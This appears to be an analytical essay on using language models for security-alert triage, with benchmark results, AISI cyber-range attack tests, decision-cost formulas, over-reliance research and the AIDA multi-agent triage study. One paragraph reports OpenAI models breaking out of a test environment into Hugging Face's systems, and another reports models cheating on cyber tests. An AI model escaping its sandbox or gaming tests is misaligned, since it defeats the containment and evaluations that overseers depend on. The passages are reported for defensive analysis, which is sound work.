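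The researchers tested triage separately, with four of the models. They ran two standard detection systems over traffic from two public research datasets, which produced one set of 100 alerts and another of 35. For each alert, the model examined the traffic and decided whether the alert was true or false.

| Model | Attacks caught, set of 100 | False alarms rejected, set of 100 | Attacks caught, set of 35 | False alarms rejected, set of 35 |
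|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

GPT-5 rejected all 80 false alarms and missed 3 of 55 attacks. Sonnet 4.5 missed only one attack but wrongly escalated 7 of the 80 false alarms. In a SOC with 9,990 harmless alerts a day, that rate would mean about 870 needless escalations, far more than a small team could read. GPT-5's result on false alarms is more promising, but 80 alerts are too few to be conclusive. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true error rate on false alarms could still be nearly 4%, or about 370 needless escalations a day.

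The harmless traffic also came from research networks, so the test included little like the authorised scans and nightly backups that make triage hard in a real company. The result is strong evidence that a model can read network traffic and recognise the harmless kind, but much weaker evidence that it can do so amid the routine activity of a particular organisation.

GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. The best evidence of how much stronger the new models are comes from tests of their ability to carry out attacks.

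### Models that break into networks

Breaking into a network also takes judgement on partial evidence. An attacker has to guess which machine is worth the effort and when to drop an idea that isn't working. As recently as April 2025, people were far better at this. The training company Hack The Box held a contest that month in which AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy problems, about as well as human teams, but fell far behind on the final challenges, which took several steps. (These are the company's own figures, in Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025).)

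The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since run them through longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, one range, The Last Ones, has around 20 machines on four subnets, and the agent starts without passwords. A full takeover takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a person would need about 20 hours.

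In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. The later Mythos version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

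Nobody was defending either network. The agents started with inside access and faced no consequences for setting off alerts, so their task was easier than that of most attackers.

AISI then built harder ranges. One, called Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. It has much stronger protection than the earlier ranges, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

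This result is evidence against the claim that models only repeat their training data. The two models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and wrote their own tools when they had none that worked. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

The network was still easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had automatic protection on its machines but no SOC, and no person or AI responded to the attack. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router error also let the models reach internal systems that should have been inaccessible at the start, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against misuse. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review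 the network's design, warned that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But it thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves.

### Whether skill in attack carries over to defence

A SOC needs a model that can defend, and skill in attack is probably not enough for that. An agent can tell when an attack has worked, because the password opens the account or the command runs. It can therefore try twenty things, drop the nineteen that fail and still succeed. A model that wrongly dismisses an alert gets no such signal. The same difference affects training, because a developer can automatically reward a model for retrieving a hidden file, but can reward it for correctly dismissing an alert only if somebody has established that the alert was harmless.

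(Even success in attack can mislead. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of models' cyber capabilities, so an agent that reaches the goal hasn't always solved the problem.)

The objection does not apply to all defensive work. When AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, each model found something worth fixing. An engineer can confirm a weakness by trying to exploit it. It is hard to confirm that nothing is wrong, which is the judgement most of triage requires.

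*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested the same models on attack and defence in July 2026. The attack test was Cybench, which has 39 challenges in which the agent must break into or decode something to retrieve hidden text. The defence test was a public exercise from the software company Splunk. The agent searches a fictional company's logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and an infection by ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files. Harder questions earn more points, and after a wrong answer the agent gets a hint and loses some points.

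The table shows five of the models. The last column gives each model's score without access to the logs, when it saw only the question and the answers to any earlier questions that question depended on.

| Model | Attack challenges solved | Defence points | Defence points without the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 92.1% | 39.3% |
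| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 91.4% | 77.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88.4% | 19.9% |

The lowest attack scores are mostly due to refusals. Fable 5 declined every attack challenge and Sol declined about nine in ten, because their developers restrict such uses. But refusals don't explain why GPT-5.5 ranked above Opus 4.8 on attack but below it on defence. GPT-5.5 solved every attack challenge it did not refuse, while Opus 4.8 solved about 80% of those it attempted and still scored 13 points higher on defence. Skill carries over to some extent, since the weakest models in the study were poor at both. Among the strong models, though, a SOC could not have picked the best defender from attack scores.

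Spending more on each attempt also helped more in attack than in defence. When Kassianik and colleagues raised the spending limit per attack challenge from $0.80 to $2.10, Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 56% to 74% in one set of runs. In defence it gained less than three points. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained about one point when its defence budget doubled, although it made nearly 500 more tool calls. The extra searches often came after the agent had overlooked the crucial evidence. This is what one would expect if persistence helps mainly where the agent can tell that it has failed.

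The defence scores, including Opus 4.8's 93.9%, are much weaker evidence than they appear, because several models could answer many of the questions without looking at any logs. The exercise has been public since 2017, and they had probably seen the answers. Fable 5's result is better evidence, because most of its points must have come from investigating. It scored 20% without the logs and 88% with them.

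Another worry is that a model's performance can change under the same name. The researchers ran Sol again after OpenAI had verified their account, and its attack score rose to 87% while its defence score fell from 91% to 79%. They can't say why, since the date and the provider's systems may have changed as well. A company that had chosen Sol for its first defence score would have ended up with a model noticeably worse at defence.

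Strong models can therefore investigate an attack when someone tells them it happened. All 31 of Splunk's questions are about intrusions that did occur in the exercise, so an agent never has to conclude that nothing happened. The agent also learns immediately when an answer is wrong, unlike an analyst who closes an alert. SIABench's triage sets do test whether a model can dismiss an alert, but only on 80 harmless alerts from research networks.

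Security companies have far more data than this, and some advertise the share of cases that their products close without a person. Even if these company claims are accurate, they measure how much work the product removes, not how often it was right to close a case. A product that dismissed every alert would close 100% of cases. To judge the claim, a buyer would need to know how many of the closed cases were attacks and how the company found out.

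It is hard to tell how many attacks a system misses from random checks of the alerts it dismissed. In the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, the system dismissed 9,794 alerts, 4 of which were attacks. A reviewer would find, on average, one attack for about every 2,400 alerts reopened. Planting known attacks and counting how many the system catches takes much less work.

A model can be tested more thoroughly than an analyst, an advantage that its supporters could emphasise more. An organisation can run a model on a thousand planted attacks before trusting it with a real alert, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes something. Nobody can test an analyst this way, because the analyst would get tired and notice the pattern. However, the test covers only attacks that the defenders were able to think of.

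## The view that models may decide within limits fixed beforehand

An organisation can give a model some authority without first settling whether it has anything like intuition. It only has to decide which judgements the model may make alone. An administrator can quickly unlock an account that the model locked by mistake, but a wrongly closed alert may give an intruder months to work. Even if the model is equally good at both judgements, letting it lock accounts is far less risky than letting it close alerts.

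### Sorting decisions by the damage a mistake does

On this view, a model's authority should depend on whether someone can undo the decision, how many machines and people it affects, and how much harm a missed attack would do. Ghanem (2026) gives the most detailed version in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. He also considers whether a person has time to review the decision, whether anything independent of the model can check it, and whether an attacker can shape the evidence. He ranks reversibility first because an error does limited harm if someone can undo it. The table gives some of his verdicts.

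| Decision | Most authority the model may have |
|---|---|
| Add background to alerts and rank them | Acts alone |
| Block an address, with the block expiring automatically | Acts alone within preset limits; people audit a sample afterwards |
| Cut off a working server | The same if staff have tested automatic restoration; otherwise a person approves first |
| Interpret odd behaviour where an attacker may have shaped what counts as normal | Advises only |
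| Change the limits | None; a named person decides |

Government advice is similar. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends giving agents more autonomy in stages. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the guidance as advising that a person approve actions "where the cost of error is high", such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. According to TechInformed, the agencies also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. This is sensible because deleting logs can destroy the evidence that the deletion was a mistake.

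Limits help only if the agent can't get around them. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by repeating its advice on approval points and reversible actions. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards for that test, so a SOC's agent is less likely to behave this way. But the models still got past a technical barrier, which is a good reason to give agents no access to the most damaging actions.

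Dismissing an alert is hard to place in Ghanem's scheme. It changes nothing on the network and anyone can reopen the case, but nobody does so without a reason, and any intruder carries on in the meantime. Ghanem lets models rank alerts alone on the grounds that ranking takes no action on the company's systems. In a SOC that never clears its queue, though, ranking an alert last has the same effect as dismissing it. He also allows full autonomy only where attackers have little influence over the evidence, and attackers influence much of what appears in an alert.

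### How sure a model must be to dismiss an alert

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *M* the cost of missing the attack, *R* the cost of a human review, and *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the attack if there is one. Dismissing the alert costs *pM* on average. Reviewing it always costs *R*, and the reviewer may still miss the attack, so the average cost is *R* + (1 − *d*)*pM*. Dismissing is cheaper when

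*pM* < *R* + (1 − *d*)*pM*,

which simplifies to *pdM* < *R*. The left-hand side is the damage that a review prevents on average, so a review is worth its cost when it prevents more damage than that.

Suppose a missed attack costs $500,000, a review costs $50 and the reviewer catches every attack. The model should dismiss an alert only if the probability of an attack is below 1 in 10,000. If it is 90% confident that an alert is harmless, there is still a 1 in 10 chance of an attack, so dismissing the alert would cost $50,000 on average to save a $50 review. Even an accurate confidence of 99.9% is too low, and the model should pass the alert on.

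| Cost of a miss | Chance that the reviewer catches the attack | Dismiss if the probability of an attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000,000 | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| $500,000 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| $500,000 | 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| $500,000 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| $50,000 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The threshold rises when misses cost less, because the company can afford to dismiss more alerts. It also rises when reviewers are worse, even though dismissing an alert is then just as dangerous as before. If a reviewer catches only one attack in ten, the review is no longer worth $50. A manager could use this to argue that careless reviewers should review fewer alerts, when it might be much better to make them more careful.

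The company can estimate *p* without relying on the model's own figure. If the model dismisses nearly all harmless alerts, the share of attacks among its dismissals is roughly *b*(1 − *r*), where *b* is the base rate and *r* is recall, which the company can measure by planting attacks. The system in the earlier example, with a recall of 60%, let 4 attacks through among its 9,794 dismissals, or about 1 in 2,450, which is four times the threshold. It would need a recall of just over 90% to get below 1 in 10,000. GPT-5 exceeded that in the triage test by Jajodia and colleagues, missing 3 of 55 attacks, but with so few attacks its true miss rate could be as high as 15%.

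This average can hide dangerous exceptions. An alert on the payroll server may be no more likely to be an attack than one on a meeting-room display, but missing it would do far more harm, so it needs a stricter threshold. A miss can also be less harmful than it seems if the same attack sets off other alerts that an analyst does read.

The larger difficulty is that a SOC can't simply buy more reviews. Reviewing all 9,794 dismissed alerts would cost about $490,000, well below the $2 million expected loss from four missed attacks. But at half an hour each, it would also take about 600 people a day. When analysts are short of time, reading one alert may keep them from finding an attack in another. It is then sensible to rank alerts by *pdM* and read from the top. The cut-off depends on how many people the SOC has, so the alerts below it aren't necessarily safe.

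The same kind of calculation gives a very different answer for locking an account. Suppose that locking out an intruder prevents $50,000 of damage, and locking out an innocent employee costs $100 in lost work. A lock is then worthwhile if the chance of an intruder is above about 1 in 500. So the model should lock an account that it is 99% sure is innocent, although it should not dismiss an alert that it is 99% sure is harmless. (An attacker might exploit this by provoking thousands of locks at once, which would cost far more than $100 each. Ghanem's limits for automatic blocking therefore include a cap on how often it can happen.)

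Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people.

### Approving every verdict, or fixing the limits first

A company can arrange that final check in two ways. In the first, the model investigates every alert and proposes a verdict, which a person approves or rejects. In the second, a fixed rule sorts the alerts before the model gives any verdict. The rule might send every alert about the payroll server to an analyst, who investigates without seeing any verdict from the model. It might let the model close alerts about the company's own scheduled scans, provided the inventory confirms which machine ran them. People would later audit a sample of the closed alerts.

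Analysts who must approve every verdict may not have time to check them, so requiring approval can be less safe than it sounds. It does make a person responsible for each verdict. But a team that can investigate 200 alerts a day at half an hour each has 100 hours. If it uses them to approve 10,000 verdicts, it has 36 seconds for each, which is enough time for an analyst to read the model's summary but not to check it against the logs.

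Ghanem argues that people catch more errors by auditing a sample of the cases a model closed within well-chosen limits than by approving large numbers of its verdicts. He bases this on research showing that people monitor reliable machines carelessly, and he treats his central claims as hypotheses still to be tested. The claim is plausible for recurring mistakes, because an audit can uncover a pattern and lead to a better rule. An audit is much less likely to catch a single attack, which may never be in the sample.

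A person's approval adds protection only if the person and the model make different mistakes. Ghanem gives a formula for this, which he developed for programs that write code and programs that check it. Applied to triage, with *m* as the model's miss rate and *h* as the reviewer's, it becomes

share of attacks that both miss = *mh* + covariance.

The covariance is positive when the reviewer tends to miss the same attacks as the model. Suppose the model misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and the reviewer misses 20% overall. If their mistakes are unrelated, 20 of those 100 attacks get past both. If the reviewer catches only half of the model's misses, 50 get through. If the reviewer always accepts a dismissal, all 100 do. So the *d* in the dismissal rule must be the reviewer's success rate on the attacks that the model missed, which may be far lower than the reviewer's success rate on attacks in general.

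A second model would be cheaper than a human reviewer, but it may miss the same things as the first. Ghanem cites research in which different language models made more similar errors as they became more capable.

Fixed limits can fail because people have to write them in advance. An intruder who takes over the company's scanner, for example, could hide among the alerts that the model is allowed to close. Limits also tend to loosen, because analysts complain about the extra work when the limits are too strict, but nobody notices that they are too generous until a break-in is discovered. Ghanem would therefore record who approved each loosening.

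The limits should also depend on facts that the model doesn't supply, such as which machine is involved. The six agencies recommend that agents stop and ask a person when uncertain, but also warn that models are not typically trained to recognise when a question is beyond their knowledge. A rule that relies on the model's own uncertainty would fail when the model is confidently wrong.

### Whether reviewers keep judging for themselves

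The main objection to both arrangements is that people stop judging for themselves. Thurner and colleagues asked practitioners to rate five risks of using language models, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. A few practitioners admitted that they didn't always check a model's output, and mentioned time pressure, exhaustion and feeling less responsible when they shared a decision with a machine.

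*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains in its review of earlier research that over-reliance leads to two kinds of error. People follow wrong advice, and they overlook problems that the machine didn't point out. For example, an analyst might approve a model's mistaken dismissal, or stop hunting for intruders because the model has found none. The second error can happen even under well-chosen limits.

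The most direct evidence from security comes from a small study. *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) compared two focus groups of master's students with a background in security. One group of 11 worked unaided, and the other group of 10 could use any language model they liked. Both did six tasks, including recognising phishing emails, ranking passwords by strength and choosing a response to suspicious log entries.

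The students with a model generally did better on the easy and medium tasks. The widest gap was on a harmless email, which 88% of them correctly identified as harmless, compared with 18% of the unaided group. They did worse on one of the hard questions, where several chose the wrong defence. Their answers were also more alike. All of them matched decoy systems with skilled, persistent intruders, while only six of the 11 unaided students did. That was a sensible choice, but if every analyst in a SOC gets ideas from the same model, colleagues are less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

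Pekaric and colleagues conclude that models can encourage over-reliance, especially among less resilient people, but their evidence is weak. They don't report how often students accepted wrong suggestions, which is needed to measure over-reliance. In the group that had a model, accuracy was strongly correlated with resilience, as measured by a questionnaire on recovering from stress. But that group's resilience scores were so close together that the correlation depends on differences of a point or two among ten people.

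The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. This is worrying for a SOC, where an analyst can agree with a dismissal in one click but may need half an hour of work to disagree.

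But people don't always defer to AI. Default judgments are court rulings against someone who hasn't responded to a claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who reviewed such cases with and without an AI assistant. The assisted reviewers caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by trusting it too much. However, the assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement they checked, so they had a lot to gain from its advice. Checking a court file against a list of requirements is also probably easier than checking that a set of logs contains no sign of an intruder.

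How easily people can check an answer seems to matter in general. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and other research in which explanations reduced this overreliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. A model's account of why an alert is harmless may therefore do more harm than good if the analyst cannot check it quickly.

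People also rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its answer. This is impractical if an analyst must approve every verdict, because the analyst would have to investigate all 10,000 alerts first and the model would save no work. Analysts can do it for the few hundred alerts that a fixed rule reserves for people. Over-reliance is therefore a stronger objection to having people approve every verdict, with the model's answer in front of them, than to fixed limits.

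A SOC could plant some known attacks among the closed cases its auditors read. This may keep the auditors alert, and it would let the SOC measure how many of the planted attacks they catch. Ghanem cites research in which experts grew careless because a machine was reliably right, and became vigilant again when its reliability varied.

Practitioners already spend a good deal of time checking AI output. *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), from the professional certification body ISC2, reports a May 2026 survey of 856 security professionals who use AI at work. In the survey, 65% said they had spent more time over the previous year deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63% said they had spent more time checking AI output. Their employers don't always make checking possible. About a quarter said they were often expected to act on AI output without fully understanding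 how it was produced, and another 40% said this happened sometimes.

ISC2 also says 89% had seen AI recommendations lead to wrong outcomes at their organisations. This figure comes from a question about who is held accountable when that happens. Just over 10% said they hadn't come across such a case, and ISC2 counted everyone else as having seen one. But some of the 50% who said human decision-makers are accountable may have been describing company policy, so the true figure could be lower. The survey also has no figure for how often the AI was right, or how often people were wrong without it.

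### What analysts lose when a model takes the routine cases

Fixed limits reduce over-reliance but may worsen analysts' loss of skill. If the model closes the routine alerts, analysts get less practice with the ordinary traffic that helps them notice when something doesn't fit.

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill this way comes from colonoscopy. After doctors began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, they found at least one in 22.4% of procedures done without AI, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out why this result is contested. The study followed only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

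Experiments with AI help on short tasks suggest the same thing, but they involve learners more than experts. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was taken away. Weaker solvers may have asked for more help, so this alone doesn't prove that the help caused the difference. In the study's model of ability, progress was more closely linked to how much people still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked for help. This would be a reason for analysts to form their own view before consulting a language model.

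*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) is closer to security work, because its participants had to spot fakes. Over four weeks of practice with an AI, they shifted from questioning it towards agreeing with it. Without the AI, they became worse at recognising fake content but no worse at recognising real content. If analysts changed in the same way, they would miss more attacks while still handling harmless alerts well, and the SOC would have little reason to notice.

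Nobody seems to have measured this in a SOC. In the ISC2 survey, 37% said AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace and 36% said it had not. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews the wider research and notes that studies comparing heavier and lighter users at one point in time can't show that anyone's skill has declined.

A SOC can guard against the loss before anyone knows how large it is. Ghanem recommends scheduling practice without AI as a safeguard. The fixed rule could send analysts a random share of the routine alerts that the model would otherwise close, mixed with some planted attacks. At half an hour each, 20 such alerts a day would take ten hours, a tenth of the example team's investigation time. The analysts would keep in practice, and the company could regularly compare their accuracy with the model's.

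## How thoroughly models investigate before they decide

A model needs evidence before it can decide anything, whether alone or within limits. An alert is only a line or two of text, so the analyst who receives it has to choose which logs to search, for which machines and over what period, and when to stop. Unless she finds an intruder, it is hard to know when to stop, because the alert may be harmless or she may have looked in the wrong place. Defenders of human intuition would expect an experienced analyst to sense which is true.

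In SIABench's triage test, each alert came with the relevant network traffic, so models did not have to decide how much evidence to look for. Tsegai and colleagues left the model to search for evidence itself.

### A model that has to find its own evidence

To build their test, ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of logs from a staged attack through the kind of software that analysts use, and its detection rules generated alerts. The attacker searched a company website for hidden pages and for weaknesses in WordPress, the program that ran the site, then scanned other services and gained administrator rights on a machine. The researchers sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack.

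The researchers gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, one alert at a time. It could look up related alerts by rule, machine and time, follow an address or a user name through the logs, count events, look for unusual spikes and identify machines. Then it had to escalate the alert or dismiss it. The researchers organised the model's work in five ways common in research on agents.

| Method | How the model reaches a verdict | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
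|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes itself checking questions, answers them and revises | 158 (70.2%) |

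Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best. Chain-of-Verification missed 67 more attacks than Direct-Prompt, even though it processed more than six times as much text per alert. The model closed cases much too readily, whereas practitioners complain that models raise too many false alarms. Direct-Prompt wrongly escalated only one of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

GPT-4.1 could recognise most of these attacks. At least one of the five methods caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, but all five agreed on only 32. With the same logs, whether the model got the answer right depended on how it investigated and perhaps on luck. A SOC could run all five methods and escalate an alert whenever any of them did. This would have cut the misses to 12%, but it would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts, or 14% of them. At that rate, a SOC with 9,990 harmless alerts a day would escalate about 1,400 of them.

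### Why the attacks got through

Tsegai and colleagues checked what the model had found before each verdict in all 6,235 investigations. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, and 30.3% when at least one did. The pattern was the same for Direct-Prompt (80.0% and 27.6%) and Self-Refine (96.2% and 37.6%).

An empty search shows only that one particular search found nothing. The model may have chosen too short a period or the wrong user name. How much an empty search should count depends on how often attacks and harmless events each produce one:

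odds of an attack after the search = odds before × (share of attacks with an empty search ÷ share of harmless alerts with an empty search).

In this test, the model found nothing and dismissed the alert in 19% of its investigations of attacks and 18% of its investigations of harmless alerts. Because these shares are so close, finding nothing should have barely changed the odds that an alert was an attack. The model was right in 82% of these dismissals, which made the habit look sensible, but 82% of all the alerts in the test were harmless. In a SOC where one alert in a thousand is an attack, the same habit would be right about 99.9% of the time, so people would have little reason to question it.

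Misreading empty searches can't explain every miss, since only 211 of the 602 misses across the five methods followed an investigation that found nothing at all. Investigations where only some searches came back empty seem to have contributed too. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned something, but only 11.9% after two searches had come back empty. This is a correlation, and attacks that leave few traces are probably harder to recognise however the model interprets an empty result. Still, Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated similar numbers of the 120 attack alerts for which both found records, 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often found nothing.

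Self-review made the verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 of its verdicts on review, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. Both methods were only slightly better than chance at choosing which verdicts to reverse. About 9% of Self-Refine's verdicts were wrong before the review, so reversing 95 at random would have corrected about 9. Reversing 157 of Chain-of-Verification's verdicts at random would have corrected about 15.

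The two methods made different kinds of errors. Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals to escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification dismissed attacks it had already recognised, catching 121 before the review and 67 after it. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted the ones it already had.

The model also investigated no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. A careful investigator would check more before a dismissal, since a dismissed alert may never get a second look. All five methods made roughly as many searches before dismissals as before escalations, and four of them made fewer successful searches before dismissals. ReAct, for instance, averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. None of the methods required the model to check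 more before a dismissal.

### AIDA, and which part of it helps

To remedy these failures, Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA, which divides the investigation among four roles. The Strategist decides what to search for and proposes a verdict, citing the evidence for it. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches and records the results, distinguishing searches that found nothing from those that failed to run. The Adversary looks for evidence against the proposed verdict, or for something important that is missing. The Judge makes the final decision or orders another round of searching. All four work from a shared record that they can add to but not change. The Strategist gets five searches per round, for at most three rounds.

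The Adversary sees the Strategist's evidence and verdict but not its reasoning, because the researchers thought a reviewer who reads the reasoning is likely to agree with it. The Judge applies a stricter standard to dismissals. It may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of an attack, and may dismiss one only if it has found an innocent explanation or the search was complete enough to justify closing the case.

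In one example, an employee's account had logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist gave 95% confidence that this was an attack, because no person logs in that fast but a script using a stolen password might. The Adversary pointed out that every login had succeeded and came from the same address inside the company, which also happens when a mail program keeps reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

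On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%. It escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), more than any of the five methods, but 18.0% of all alerts were attacks, and only 12 of those it escalated were harmless. It also caught 23 of the 26 attacks that all five methods had missed. It searched about twice as often before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and it always found some records before reaching a verdict on an attack alert. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

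If these rates held in the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, AIDA would escalate about 117 alerts a day needlessly. It would miss one attack for about every 32,000 alerts it dismissed, well below the limit of 1 in 10,000 calculated for a $500,000 break-in. Running it would cost about $1,100 a day.

The debate between the agents reduced false alarms but didn't prevent the missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time changing a mistaken escalation to a dismissal. Without these reversals, AIDA would have raised 43 false alarms instead of 12. But the Judge never escalated an attack that the Strategist had recommended dismissing, and it never ordered a second round.

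Tsegai and colleagues also removed roles one at a time, on a smaller set of 300 alerts.

| Roles at work | Attacks caught, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 51 | 9 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 |
| All three | 50 | 1 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system while processing less than a fifth of the text. It uses the same GPT-4.1 model that missed at least 40% of attacks under the other methods. Its instructions probably explain much of the difference. The Strategist is told that missing an attack is far worse than raising a false alarm, that it should try other searches when one finds little, and that finding nothing is not evidence of harmlessness. The Executor's tidier records may also have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

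This supports letting models take over triage, because a few paragraphs of advice are easy to give a model, while an analyst might need years to learn not to trust an empty search. But the researchers wrote the advice after studying hundreds of the model's failures, so it relies on human judgement about where the model goes wrong. A SOC would have to do similar work for failures that this test didn't reveal.

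The advice also doesn't work for every model. The researchers ran all of AIDA's roles on five models that anyone can download.

| Model | Attacks caught, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 50 | 1 |
| Gemma4 31B | 54 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 43 |

Qwen3.5 9B, which has 9 billion parameters (adjustable values) and can run on a single good computer, did exactly as well as GPT-4.1. Models up to thirteen times its size did worse. With more rounds of investigation, GPT-OSS corrected seven wrong verdicts and changed no correct ones to wrong, while Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 but changed 33 correct ones to wrong.

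### How much ALERT-BENCH can show

Two detection rules account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. One fires when the web server rejects a request, and the other when it rejects several from the same source. No harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. Someone who knew this could have escalated every alert from these two rules, dismissed the rest, and caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms. AIDA caught 96.9% of the attacks and raised 12 false alarms.

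Nobody could have been sure beforehand that the instruction would work, and it would fail at most companies, where any visitor who follows a broken link can cause such an error. But an analyst who had spent a few days on this network might well have noticed the pattern, so AIDA's result is less impressive than it looks. The failure of the five methods looks worse, though, because GPT-4.1 missed at least 40% of attacks that were unusually easy to tell from the harmless events around them.

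Some of those misses may also reflect disagreement about which alerts deserve an analyst's time. Nearly all of the attack alerts came from someone probing a website, which happens constantly to anything connected to the internet. A busy SOC might not want to hear about every probe, and a model that closed such an alert would have done little harm.

The five remaining attack alerts were three scans of other services and two signs of the attacker gaining administrator rights. AIDA caught one of the five. That is far too few to support a conclusion, but administrator rights matter much more to an attacker than a list of web pages. (Some misses were close to unavoidable. Three of AIDA's seven were alerts whose log line was identical, apart from the time and a process number, to one from a harmless event.)

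AIDA's instructions fit this kind of attack fairly well. They tell the Strategist that for scans and probes, the alert text may be the only sign of an attack. The researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days.

They then ran AIDA, with the same instructions, on a different staged attack that included password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attacks among 337 alerts and escalated 2 harmless alerts. This is reassuring, although the logs belong to the same collection and the researchers did not run the other five methods on them. The comparison between 40.4% and 3.1% therefore comes from a single scenario.

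The one attack AIDA missed there shows a limit of reviewing a verdict without searching again. The Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so it found only the alert it had started from. A search for other requests at the same time would have turned up more than one similar probe, and perhaps hundreds. The Adversary and the Judge had the same limited evidence and agreed with the Strategist. Ghanem's warning about reviewers who share a model's mistakes applies to them, since all three roles ran on one model and relied on the same searches.

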